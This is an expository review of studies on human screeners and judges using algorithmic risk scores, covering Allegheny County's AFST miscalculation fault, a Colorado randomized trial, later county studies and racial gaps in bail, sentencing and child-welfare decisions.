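When screeners ran the AFST, some of its searches of the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so the model scored certain families as if part of their history did not exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to study how staff respond to wrong scores, which would be unethical to test deliberately with real allegations of abuse.

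The researchers compared the score each screener saw with the score the same model produces from the right data. The second score is "correct" only in that it is calculated properly, and it may still predict badly. Some differences between the two scores have harmless causes, such as a change after the first call in who is listed as the perpetrator, though these changes probably affect the score less than wrong data does.

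*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer 2022 paper by the same team (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 that staff could choose to investigate or close. The score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and right in 22 percent. Most errors were small, and the score was off by more than 5 points in 10 percent of cases.

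The fault had a larger effect on the flag for automatic investigation, which depended on a removal score of at least 18. These totals come from the paper's counts:

| | Staff saw a flag | Staff saw no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault removed almost seven in ten of the flags that staff should have seen, and it created very few false ones. The county's agreement rate of 61 percent covers only the flags that appeared on the screen, so it leaves out most of the families that should have had a flag in these months.

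### One report with two scores

Suppose a teacher calls because two young children keep coming to school hungry. The family has had four earlier reports and a closed case, but the database search returns zero for both. The screener sees a score of 13 and no flag. With the right data, the family would have had a removal score of 18 and a flag. (The family is invented, but the rates below are real.)

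If the screener treated this 13 like any other, she would probably close the report. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff did something different:

| Reports with a shown score of 11–15 | Screened in | Accepted for services after an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Shown score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Shown score was right or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Out of 100 reports whose displayed scores were too low, staff investigated nearly 60, and about 30 families went on to receive services. Out of 100 other reports with the same displayed scores, staff investigated about 30, and 4 or 5 families received services.

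The invented family's chance of an investigation was probably higher than 60 percent, because its correct score called for a flag. After the launch, staff screened in 71 percent of reports whose correct score called for one. The rate was about the same whatever score staff saw, even when the removal score they were shown was more than 12 points too low.

The pattern also appears at the bottom of the scale. Staff investigated around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest correct scores. Overall, their decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, better than the displayed ones.

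### Did screeners spot the errors?

A screener might see the 13, read about the four earlier reports and conclude that the score cannot be right. Or she might base every decision on the call and the records, and pay little attention to the score. She would investigate the family in both cases, but in the second she need not have noticed the error. The correct score summarizes many of the same records she reads, so her decisions would match it better than the faulty score even if she never looked at the score on her screen.

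De-Arteaga and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, writing that staff were seemingly able to identify scores that were too low. Their main finding, that staff followed the recommendation less often when the score shown was wrong, is true under either explanation.

Some evidence favors the second possibility. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners were unaware of the fault, which lasted until February 2019. If they had often seen scores that clearly contradicted the records, someone would probably have noticed a pattern. This evidence is not conclusive, because a screener who doubts a single score may blame the model's limits rather than the software.

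Staff investigated families who should have had a flag about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. This is harder to explain by screeners noticing wrong scores, because a screener might notice that a 4 should have been an 18 but could hardly tell that a 16 should have been an 18.

Much of the apparent correction is also unrelated to the score. Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with the same displayed score and found that staff were 27 percentage points more likely to screen in those whose scores were too low. The gap fell to 16 points after they adjusted for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 points after they also adjusted for the allegations, the people involved and whether the caller was legally required to report. The remaining gap may partly reflect criminal and other records that screeners could look up but the comparison leaves out.

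The fault also did not affect families at random, because a search that wrongly returns zero removes information only from families with a history. Fogliato and colleagues found that, among families with the same correct score, staff more often investigated those given a score that was too low than those scored correctly. If staff had only corrected for the error, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate, so the families scored too low must have differed in other ways that worried staff.

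A better test would be to check how often staff investigated the same kinds of families before the tool existed, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they cannot tell which earlier reports it would have affected.

Screeners still paid some attention to the tool. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, the screen-in rate for reports whose correct score called for a flag rose from 65 percent before the launch to 77 percent afterward. For other reports, it fell from 61 to 49 percent. These rates are higher than those in the 2020 paper, presumably because the two papers selected reports differently. Most of the reports in the first group had no flag on the screen, so the flag alone cannot explain the rise. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the scores screeners saw for these families were usually still fairly high. They also suggest that the tool may have drawn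 more attention to family history.

Staff therefore seem to have based their decisions mainly on other information and only partly on the score. That protected families from the fault, but it also limits how much an accurate score can help. If staff investigate a family equally often whether they see a 6 or an 18, replacing the 6 with the 18 changes little.

### Over-reliance on faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. It can lead to omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because no warning appeared, as when a pilot relies on cockpit alerts and stops checking the instruments. A commission error is an action based on a false warning, such as ordering an unnecessary medical test. On the hotline, an omission error would be closing a report about a child in danger because the score was low,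 and a commission error would be investigating a family because the score was too high.

Fogliato and colleagues find strong evidence that staff avoided omission errors. Staff investigated families despite scores that were too low, and those investigations led to services or a reopened case more often than investigations of correctly scored families. These outcomes are an imperfect check because they depend on decisions by other staff who can read the same records. In addition, only a family with a closed case can have it reopened, and the fault tended to erase that kind of history.

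The evidence on commission errors is weaker and less reassuring. When the shown score was too high, staff mostly investigated about as often as when the same score was right. They investigated clearly less often only at the top of the scale.

The 2020 paper also reports that staff screened in 66 percent of all flagged reports, but 57 percent of those with a false flag. This 9-point gap could easily be due to chance, because the longer paper counts only 41 false flags. If the gap is real, it suggests that staff noticed some of the errors, particularly since they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report.

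The result also depends on which reports are used for comparison. Families with real flags had higher correct scores, so staff had other reasons to investigate them more often. When Fogliato and colleagues compared falsely flagged families with similar families who had no flag, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the flged families. The investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. The increase in investigations would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but not at the stricter 1 percent level the researchers used. They conclude that staff may have relied somewhat too much on the flag.

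Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may find it harder to identify scores that are too high, or may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. A low score is also easier to challenge. A screener who finds four earlier reports has a specific reason to doubt a 13, but nothing in the file will show her that a 17 should have been a 12.

Mistakes in recommended sentences had the opposite effect in Maryland, where Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied them. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges there became more lenient toward violent offenders when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. People may therefore resist faulty advice mainly when following it would lead to the outcome they most want to avoid.

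### Did experienced screeners do better?

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the AFST existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether this helped them cope with wrong scores. If so, the protection would fade as those screeners left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested the idea by dividing 76 screeners into three groups:

- 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it;
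- 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch and handled at least 300;
- 49 temporary screeners, a group that included everyone else.

Senior screeners sent more families for investigation than junior screeners did at every score shown, and their decisions depended slightly less on the score. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the screen-in rate of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Moving from a score of 1 to a score of 20 would therefore raise the chance of an investigation by about 15 percentage points with a senior screener and 21 with a junior one.

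This fits the idea that people who learned the job without the tool rely on it less. However, the temporary screeners had less regular experience with both the job and the tool, yet their decisions depended on the score about as much as the senior screeners' did. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. The three groups had almost the same average scores, but a score may not capture what makes a case complex.

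Experience made no detectable difference to how well screeners compensated for wrong scores. For reports without a flag, a score that was too low was associated with a higher screen-in rate than a correct score, by 14 percentage points among senior screeners, 15 among junior ones and 14 among temporary ones. The junior screeners did as well as the senior ones despite never having done this job without the AFST, which suggests that access to the call and the records mattered more than years on the hotline. But junior screeners worked alongside senior ones and may have learned from them, so the result does not show what would happen after all the senior staff had left.

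Cheng and Chouldechova did not measure whether anyone's decisions were good. A senior screener who investigates more families may be finding more children in danger or investigating more families without cause.

### What screeners know that the model does not

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They visited about five years after the launch, after the county had fixed the fault, so they could not observe how staff dealt with the faulty scores. But they saw staff check scores against information the model lacked, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had suspected.

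In one case, a family had a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the recommendation. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff sent the report for investigation.

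Screeners also think about why someone is calling. Parents in a custody dispute may repeatedly file what staff call "retaliation reports" against each other. Each one adds to the family's count of past reports, which raises the score. The model has included the type of allegation since 2018, but only as a broad category such as "Parent/Child Conflict", which leaves out most of what the caller said.

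Interviews and observation cannot show how often screeners' judgments are right. A parent in a bitter custody dispute may also be telling the truth about abuse, and a screener who has learned to recognize retaliatory reports could dismiss a true one.

Some scores, such as high scores for truant teenagers, seem wrong to staff because screeners want to know whether the child is safe now, while the AFST estimates risk over the next two years.

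### Guessing at the model

To recognize a miscalculated score, a screener needs some idea of what the right one would be. The county told staff little about how the model works because its designers feared that people would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff tried to work out for themselves how the model worked. They reran the tool with small changes, such as leaving out a relative, and informally bet on the score in advance.

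Call screeners' guesses about what affects the score were often, but not always, right. Several believed that a report with more people in it gets a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but more children lower it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then saw a score rise after new allegations of neglect and substance abuse were on file. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Staff who are used to unexplained changes like this are unlikely to notice a real fault.

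Staff could also influence a score before they saw it. One said they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering a report if they thought the extra entries would raise the score unfairly. If the lower score then matched the decision they already had in mind, the case would count as agreement with the tool.

### Managers who count the overrides

An analytics team discussed overrides of the high-risk default at monthly meetings. Staff did not know whether the team had an acceptable number in mind, but sensed that they had exceeded it in some months. Some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk reports went to an investigator. Another supervisor had heard complaints from caseworkers about investigations that seemed unnecessary, and found these investigations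 hard to justify to them because caseworkers do not see the score.

Staff could comment on a score they thought was wrong, but several said they got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right. Some stopped commenting. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving it. Agreement could therefore rise because staff are discouraged, even if they don't trust the scores any more than they did.

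Counting overrides would also have been a poor way to discover the fault. Until late 2018, only the high-risk flag had a default, so staff had to justify closing a flagged report but could investigate a low-scoring one without giving a reason. The fault mostly made scores too low, and screeners who compensated by sending a family for investigation overrode nothing and had no reason to write anything down. This may help explain why the fault lasted so long.

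## Does showing the score improve child-welfare decisions?

A randomized trial in Colorado suggests that showing the score can improve decisions. Children later had fewer hospital visits linked to abuse and neglect when the social workers deciding on their cases could see a risk score, even though the workers did not investigate high-scoring families more often. The evidence from Allegheny County is weaker because the main evaluation there measured later reports and case openings, not whether children were hurt.

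### A lottery among families

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from the paper's February 2026 version.

In this county, teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings and must decide unanimously whether to investigate each family. They decide to investigate about 30 percent of reports. During the trial, a team first heard the caller's account, and then one member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For families in the treatment group, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. For families in the control group, it showed no score, and the team made its decision as usual. The investigators who later visited families did not have the tool.

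Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-led the AFST's development, built the tool with colleagues. Like the AFST, it predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but it has no default or recommendation and does not use the current allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it used. They were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

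The lottery assigned whole households, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills contrast this with an early version of a trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), which assigned the tool by team and day. A family in that trial's control group could get a score the next time someone reported it, which makes the groups' long-term outcomes harder to compare.

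### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
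|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the decreases is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The main result uses a harm index that weights the six equally. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was shown, which is narrowly significant (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

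Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not how to combine them into an index. Other ways of combining them give similar results, though a plain count of separate visits falls by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.10. The share of children in the worst 1 percent on the index fell by 60 percent, which is a much clearer result statistically, but the researchers had not planned that test either. The January 2025 version of the paper reported a 29 percent fall in injuries instead of 21 percent. The evidence favors a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

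### The same number of investigations, but different families

Teams that saw the score did not investigate more families overall than teams that didn't, and they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families. In both groups, the share of families investigated barely varied with the score. A study that measured only agreement with the score would have found almost no effect from the tool.

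Child-welfare workers have sensible reasons not to follow such a score closely. State law requires them to investigate some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. It also bars them from investigating a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect. And 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

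Grimon and Mills nevertheless find signs that the teams chose better. The lottery made the two groups equally at risk, so if screened-out children fared better in the treatment group, the teams there had probably screened out safer children. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, just short of statistical significance. Some of these families received voluntary services, which may explain part of the difference. Among screened-in children, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent in the treatment group and 6 percent in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

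Choosing better which children to investigate protects them only if investigations help, and we can use these averages to estimate roughly how much they would have to help. About 70 percent of children were screened out. If these children were 0.06 standard deviations safer than their counterparts in the control group, the 30 percent who were investigated must have been about 0.14 standard deviations riskier than theirs. Yet the investigated children ended up with slightly less harm than their counterparts, so investigations in the treatment group must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child than those in the control group. That is more than a third of the gap between children who went into foster care and the rest. Such a large effect is possible if investigators reached injured children in time, but the trial did not measure it directly, and the averages are imprecise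 enough that the true figure could be much smaller.

### How a score can help people who do not follow it

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's past, leaving them more attention for the current report. Suppose one family scores 19 because of many old reports. An investigator visited two months ago, and the new caller repeats an earlier complaint about an untidy house. Another family scores 9, but the mother's new partner has just moved in and her three-year-old has a bruise. A team that sees the 19 knows right away that the first family has a long history, and can turn to what has changed. It may then reasonably investigate only the second family.

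The score estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home, but the team has to decide how much a visit would help now. A high-risk family can gain little from another investigation.

The teams' notes provide some support for this account. When the score was available, notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. Almost all of the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, such as the half in which teams expressed some uncertainty in their notes.

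The tool may also have worked simply by reminding teams to consider family history, whatever score it showed. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, but there is some evidence against it. For 11 percent of the children in the treatment group, workers looked for a score but found it temporarily unavailable, and those children did about as well as the control group. There were too few of them to settle the question.

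### Would the score have done better alone?

The county could not legally let an algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They ranked the control group by score and assumed that the top 30 percent would be investigated, the same share as in practice. They then estimated the harm under this rule:

- If the rule and the team made the same decision, they used the child's actual outcome.
- If the team had investigated but the rule would not, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favors the algorithm.
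- If the rule would have investigated but the team had not, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred, and tried a range of values for it.

Workers with the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm unless the assumed benefit was very large, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the paper's abstract, humans and the algorithm together would outperform automation. That may be true, especially since the assumptions favor the algorithm, but the simulation does not establish it for children's health. It also covers only this algorithm, which uses no information about the current call.

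A second comparison is relevant to Allegheny County's default of investigating the highest scorers. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, but only 0.1 above when it had one. This difference, too, is not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.07). A mandatory investigation might have helped many of the children whose teams had no score. Teams that saw the score already seemed to be investigating most of the children in danger, so a mandate would have added less.

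### Allegheny County before and after the AFST

Allegheny County did not use a lottery to decide which cases got a score, so Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared children reported before and after the AFST was introduced (*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, 2019). About 31,000 were reported between January 2015 and July 2016, and about 34,000 between December 2016 and May 2018. They adjusted for existing trends and for differences between the children. According to the county's summary, they left out the AFST's first four months because the tool initially gave no score unless the county already knew one of the children, which excluded many newborns (Allegheny County Department of Human Services).

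The evaluation needed a definition of an accurate decision:

| Decision | Counts as accurate if |
|---|---|
| Screen in | The investigator opens a case, or opens none but someone reports the child again within two months |
| Screen out | Nobody reports the child again within two months |

By this definition, decisions to screen in became more accurate after the launch, but part of the initial gain faded during the study period. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. Most of that decline was among children aged 4 to 6. The county stopped requiring home visits for this age group when it introduced the tool, which may explain the decline. The 11 screeners who handled many reports in both periods did not become measurably more consistent with one another.

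Part of this pattern could have appeared even if staff had become no better at judging reports. The county investigated a smaller share of reports after the launch than it had on average before. An agency that becomes more selective will usually find problems in a larger share of the families it investigates, and miss problems in a larger share of those it doesn't. Investigators may also have become more willing to open cases over the three years, even though, as the county points out, they could not see the score.

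### When the agency decides the outcome

The definition of accuracy also depends on events that may have little to do with a child's safety. If a parent in a custody dispute calls the hotline again within two months, screening out the earlier call counts as a mistake and screening it in counts as accurate, even if both calls were false. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives a similar reason for no longer using the AFST to predict new reports.

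Removal from home, which the AFST still predicts, has a different problem, because courts usually order it only after the agency has investigated and asked for it. In an invented example, 100 families have a score of 20. If the county investigates all of them, courts might remove children from 40. If it investigates a random half, courts might remove children from 20, because nobody brings the other families to court. The children are in the same danger in both cases, but the score looks twice as accurate when staff investigate every family. Even if staff had followed every flag instead of 61 percent of them, a good match between scores and later removals would not show that children were safer.

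A change in the number of removals is also hard to interpret. Removals could rise because the agency found more children in danger or because it broke up more families without good reason. If they fall, earlier help may have worked, or the agency may have overlooked abuse.

Hospital records are more independent because doctors and nurses create them, usually without knowing what the agency decided. The records still miss most neglect that does not make a child ill, and they include ordinary accidents. An investigation can lead directly to a medical visit, so the Colorado researchers ignored the first 30 days. They found no significant change in children's total hospital visits, so families had probably not just become less willing to seek care.

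Improvement is hard to measure mainly because the clearest evidence of abuse is rare. If the two groups in Colorado were about equal in size, the 16 percent fall in visits with a maltreatment diagnosis amounts to roughly four visits, far too few to distinguish from chance. Injuries are common enough to study, but many have nothing to do with maltreatment.

The trial's result depends on which outcome is measured. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in removals or new reports, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. New reports from police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. An evaluation based on the total number of new reports would probably have found no benefit.

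### Newer studies in other counties

A more recent trial found that decisions moved toward the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors saw a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

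The drop in reports is encouraging, but it may not mean that abuse fell. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the reports, so more placements could reduce new reports even if some placements were unnecessary. Hospital records like those from Colorado would help distinguish these explanations.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found smaller effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, from December 2021 screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. The conference draft, which uses about 130,000 records of reported children from 2020 to 2023, reports no clear effect on the overall screen-in rate. The modest effects it found were mostly in the first months and then faded.

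The draft is weak evidence about which families the score affected. Its abstract reports fewer investigations of low-risk families, but one comparison in the text shows more investigations of them. The researchers also lacked reliable records of which sessions took place in the morning during the period before the tool was introduced, so they could not properly check whether morning and afternoon teams already differed.

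The Colorado trial does not show whether its benefits would last. The reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but there was none for those who entered in the last quarter. However, the hospital data ended in June 2022, only three months after the trial, so a difference had little time to appear in that last group.

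## Do departures from the scores widen or narrow racial gaps?

Kentucky judges widened the gap between Black and white defendants when they departed from the recommendations, but Allegheny County's hotline staff narrowed the gap between Black and white children when they departed from the AFST. Departures in Virginia may also have slightly narrowed the racial gap in sentencing, but the evidence is weak.

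Comparing decisions before and after a tool was introduced gives a different set of results. The racial gap in non-financial release grew in Kentucky, the sentencing gap in Virginia showed no clear change, and the screening gap in Allegheny County probably shrank.

### Scores, officials and the overall gap

People often conflate three questions about race and risk scores: whether scores differ by race, whether officials treat people with the same score differently by race, and whether the overall racial gap in decisions changes once a tool is in use. The tools in Kentucky, Virginia and Allegheny County do not use race as an input, but scores can still differ by race because the inputs do. A long criminal record, for example, may reflect where police patrol as well as what a person has done.

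An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Two counties start using the same tool, which recommends releasing everyone at low risk and nobody at high risk.

| Invented figures, per 100 defendants of each race | County A: white | County A: Black | County B: white | County B: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the tool | 60 | 55 | 60 | 30 |
| Rated low risk | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
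| Released with the tool (all low risk) | 80 | 60 | 72 | 48 |

Judges in County A follow every recommendation, so they treat defendants at the same risk level identically. The overall racial gap in release rates still grows from 5 to 20 percentage points, because a larger share of the white defendants are low risk. Judges in County B release 90 percent of low-risk white defendants but only 80 percent of low-risk Black defendants. Their overall gap still shrinks from 30 points to 24, because they treated the two groups even less equally before.

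If County B's judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would have been 20 points, so their overrides added 4. A critic could therefore truthfully report that the overrides hurt Black defendants, even though the county's gap had narrowed.

### Kentucky's gap grew from 2 points to 10

In Stevenson's study of HB 463, white defendants were about 2 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to receive non-financial release before the law, and about 10 points more likely afterwards.

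Differences in the scores explain only part of that gap. In the March 2024 draft of her paper, Albright reports an average score of 6.4 for Black defendants and 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because Black defendants had more missed court dates, felony convictions and convictions for violence. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk. But the default of non-financial release also covered moderate-risk defendants, so most of this difference should not have affected who received it. If judges had followed the default in every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points. It was 9.3 points, so overrides account for about 6 points of it.

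Even if judges had fully complied, the racial gap would have been slightly wider than before the law. But both groups would have been far better off, because about nine in ten defendants would have owed no money.

Albright also compared defendants with the same score. Relative to high-risk defendants, the recommendation raised non-financial release by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, a statistically significant difference of about 8 points. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants similarly at most scores, and Black defendants with scores of 3 to 5 did slightly better than white ones. After the law, white defendants did consistently better at the scores where it recommended release. At scores of 14 and above, where the law recommended nothing, Black and white defendants still fared about the same.

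Albright's earlier 2019 paper on the reform had similar findings. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's summary, judges in whiter counties were more receptive to the default, and judges overrode it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

### Different judges or different treatment?

Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky's mostly white rural counties had changed their decisions more than judges elsewhere. After she accounted for the separate trends of local courts, the racial gap in release from jail was steady. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a statewide gap can open even when no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

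Suppose a rural county has 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones, and a city has 70 white and 30 Black. Judges in both places grant non-financial release to 30 percent of each group. After a reform, the rural judges raise their rate to 55 percent for everyone and the city judges raise theirs to 40 percent for everyone. Across the two places, 49 percent of white defendants now receive non-financial release, compared with 42 percent of Black defendants. (All these figures are invented.)

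Such an effect is likely in Kentucky because the racial makeup of defendants varies widely by county. In over half of the counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, but in a handful, more than 30 percent are. When Albright let the estimated response to the law vary by judge, the 8-point difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. She estimated that a judge whose defendants were 30 percent Black responded to the recommendation about 10 points less than one whose defendants were 5 percent Black.

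The unequal benefit came mostly from differences between judges. The remaining gap of roughly 2 points could be due to chance or to individual judges treating defendants of different races unequally. Stevenson found a steady gap in who got out of jail, while Albright found a growing gap in who had to pay bail. Many people pay a low bail and leave, so a gap in payment need not become a gap in detention.

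A Black defendant who has to find $500 in a city court may take little comfort in knowing that the judge would have asked a white defendant for the same amount. But the remedy depends on whether the gap arises within courtrooms or from differences between courts. Training judges to treat similar people in their own courtrooms alike would remove little of Kentucky's gap, whereas persuading city judges to follow the default as often as rural judges do could remove most of it.

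It is less clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give a judge less political cover in a racially mixed place. She also considers whether these judges had more experience, faced more competitive elections, or had seen more missed court dates and rearrests among people they released. Several of these conditions probably occur together in larger counties.

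### Virginia's most responsive courts

In Virginia, Black defendants scored substantially higher on the NVRA than other defendants, even when the guidelines recommended similar sentences for both. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting the tool changed racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate relative increase in Black defendants' sentences.

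A tool that gives one group higher scores does not necessarily widen the gap in sentences, because judges might have produced a similar gap without it. Stevenson and Doleac note that Virginia's judges sentenced unequally by race even without the scores. Judges also followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternative sentences, which limited the scores' effect on sentencing.

The statewide average also combines courts with different results. Stevenson and Doleac used the jump in sentences at the cut-off to identify the judges who responded most strongly to a low-risk rating. Among these judges, racial disparities grew after the tool was introduced. Part of the growth came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part from unequal treatment of defendants with the same score, since judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black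 defendants.

Stricter adherence to the scores would have widened the racial gap further if the scores alone had caused it to grow, but would have narrowed it if the only cause was judges making exceptions for white defendants. The Virginia courts that responded to the scores show signs of both causes, which may be why the simulation of full compliance is inconclusive. It suggests that disparities might have increased slightly, but Stevenson and Doleac warn that this result is not robust.

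### What the AFST would have done alone

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child-welfare agency involve a Black child. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, whose 2022 paper shares its title with the GroupLens post about the young couple, asked what would have happened if the AFST had made the screening decisions itself. (This Cheng is not the co-author of Cheng and Chouldechova.)

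Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues simulated a policy in which the tool alone screened in about as many reports as staff did. According to the Pulitzer Center, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of all other reported children. The researchers found that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff who used it. In interviews, workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for things the score left out.

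The workers' departures therefore narrowed the gap by more than half. This does not prove that the departures were good decisions, because relying partly on something other than the score usually reduces the score's racial gap, and deciding by coin toss would remove it. To know whether workers corrected unfair scores, researchers would need to know which of the families that workers left alone had children in danger.

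Cheng and Chouldechova also found that, at most values of the displayed score, staff screened in Black and white children at different rates. They attribute the difference to other features of the reports and to the software fault that miscalculated scores until 2019, because exposure to the fault was associated with race. If the fault more often erased part of a Black family's history, a Black family and a white family could both have a displayed score of 10 when the Black family's score should have been 14. Staff who read the records would then investigate the Black family more often without treating equal cases differently. They also found no evidence that senior and junior screeners differed in how race related to their decisions.

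### Allegheny County before and after the launch

A simulation of the tool alone cannot show whether Black families were better or worse off than before the county had a tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied this using 79,725 GPS reports, the type that staff may close, from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared reports that involved at least one Black child with reports that involved white children but no Black children.

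Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if it involved a Black child. That gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterwards. The software fault does not affect this second comparison, because the researchers recalculated every score from 2013 onward with a later version of the model.

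In the paper's simplest comparison, the screen-in rate fell by less than 1 percentage point for white families and by about 4 points for Black families, so the overall gap narrowed almost entirely because fewer Black families were investigated.

The change looks different at the top of the scale, at scores of 18 to 20, where the default is usually to investigate. The gap there fell by 6 points, or 65 percent. Staff screened in more high-scoring white families than before, while the rate for high-scoring Black families rose less, if at all. A default that applies to every family with a score of 18 leaves staff less room to investigate one and overlook another, but it doesn't address differences in how many families of each race reach that score.

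This helps explain how a tool with a wide racial gap of its own could narrow the gap in human decisions. Staff moved toward the scores most clearly among the highest-risk reports, where their treatment of Black and white families with similar scores had been most unequal. They did not copy the scores across the whole range, which would have brought in the tool's 20-point gap.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also tried to estimate the racial gap that remains after accounting for differences in danger. They compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, using foster-care placement within six months as a sign of maltreatment among children left at home. They could give only a range because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to children who were removed. They estimated the gap at about 9 to 10 points before the launch and 6 to 7 points afterwards.

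### Did the narrowing help children?

An investigation may protect a child or put a family through a needless ordeal, so a smaller racial gap is not an improvement in itself. A county could narrow its gap by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families without cause.

Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake:

| Share of all GPS reports | White: before | White: after | Black: before | Black: after |
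|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, but the investigator confirmed no allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both measures improved for both groups, which counts against the idea that the county closed the gap by neglecting Black children. But the measures depend on the agency's own decisions, so they are weaker evidence than hospital records would be.

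The gap in removals from home also narrowed. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the tool reduced this gap by 1.7 points, or 48 percent, with a margin of error from no reduction to about 3.5 points. The estimate uses abuse reports that staff must always investigate as a control group.

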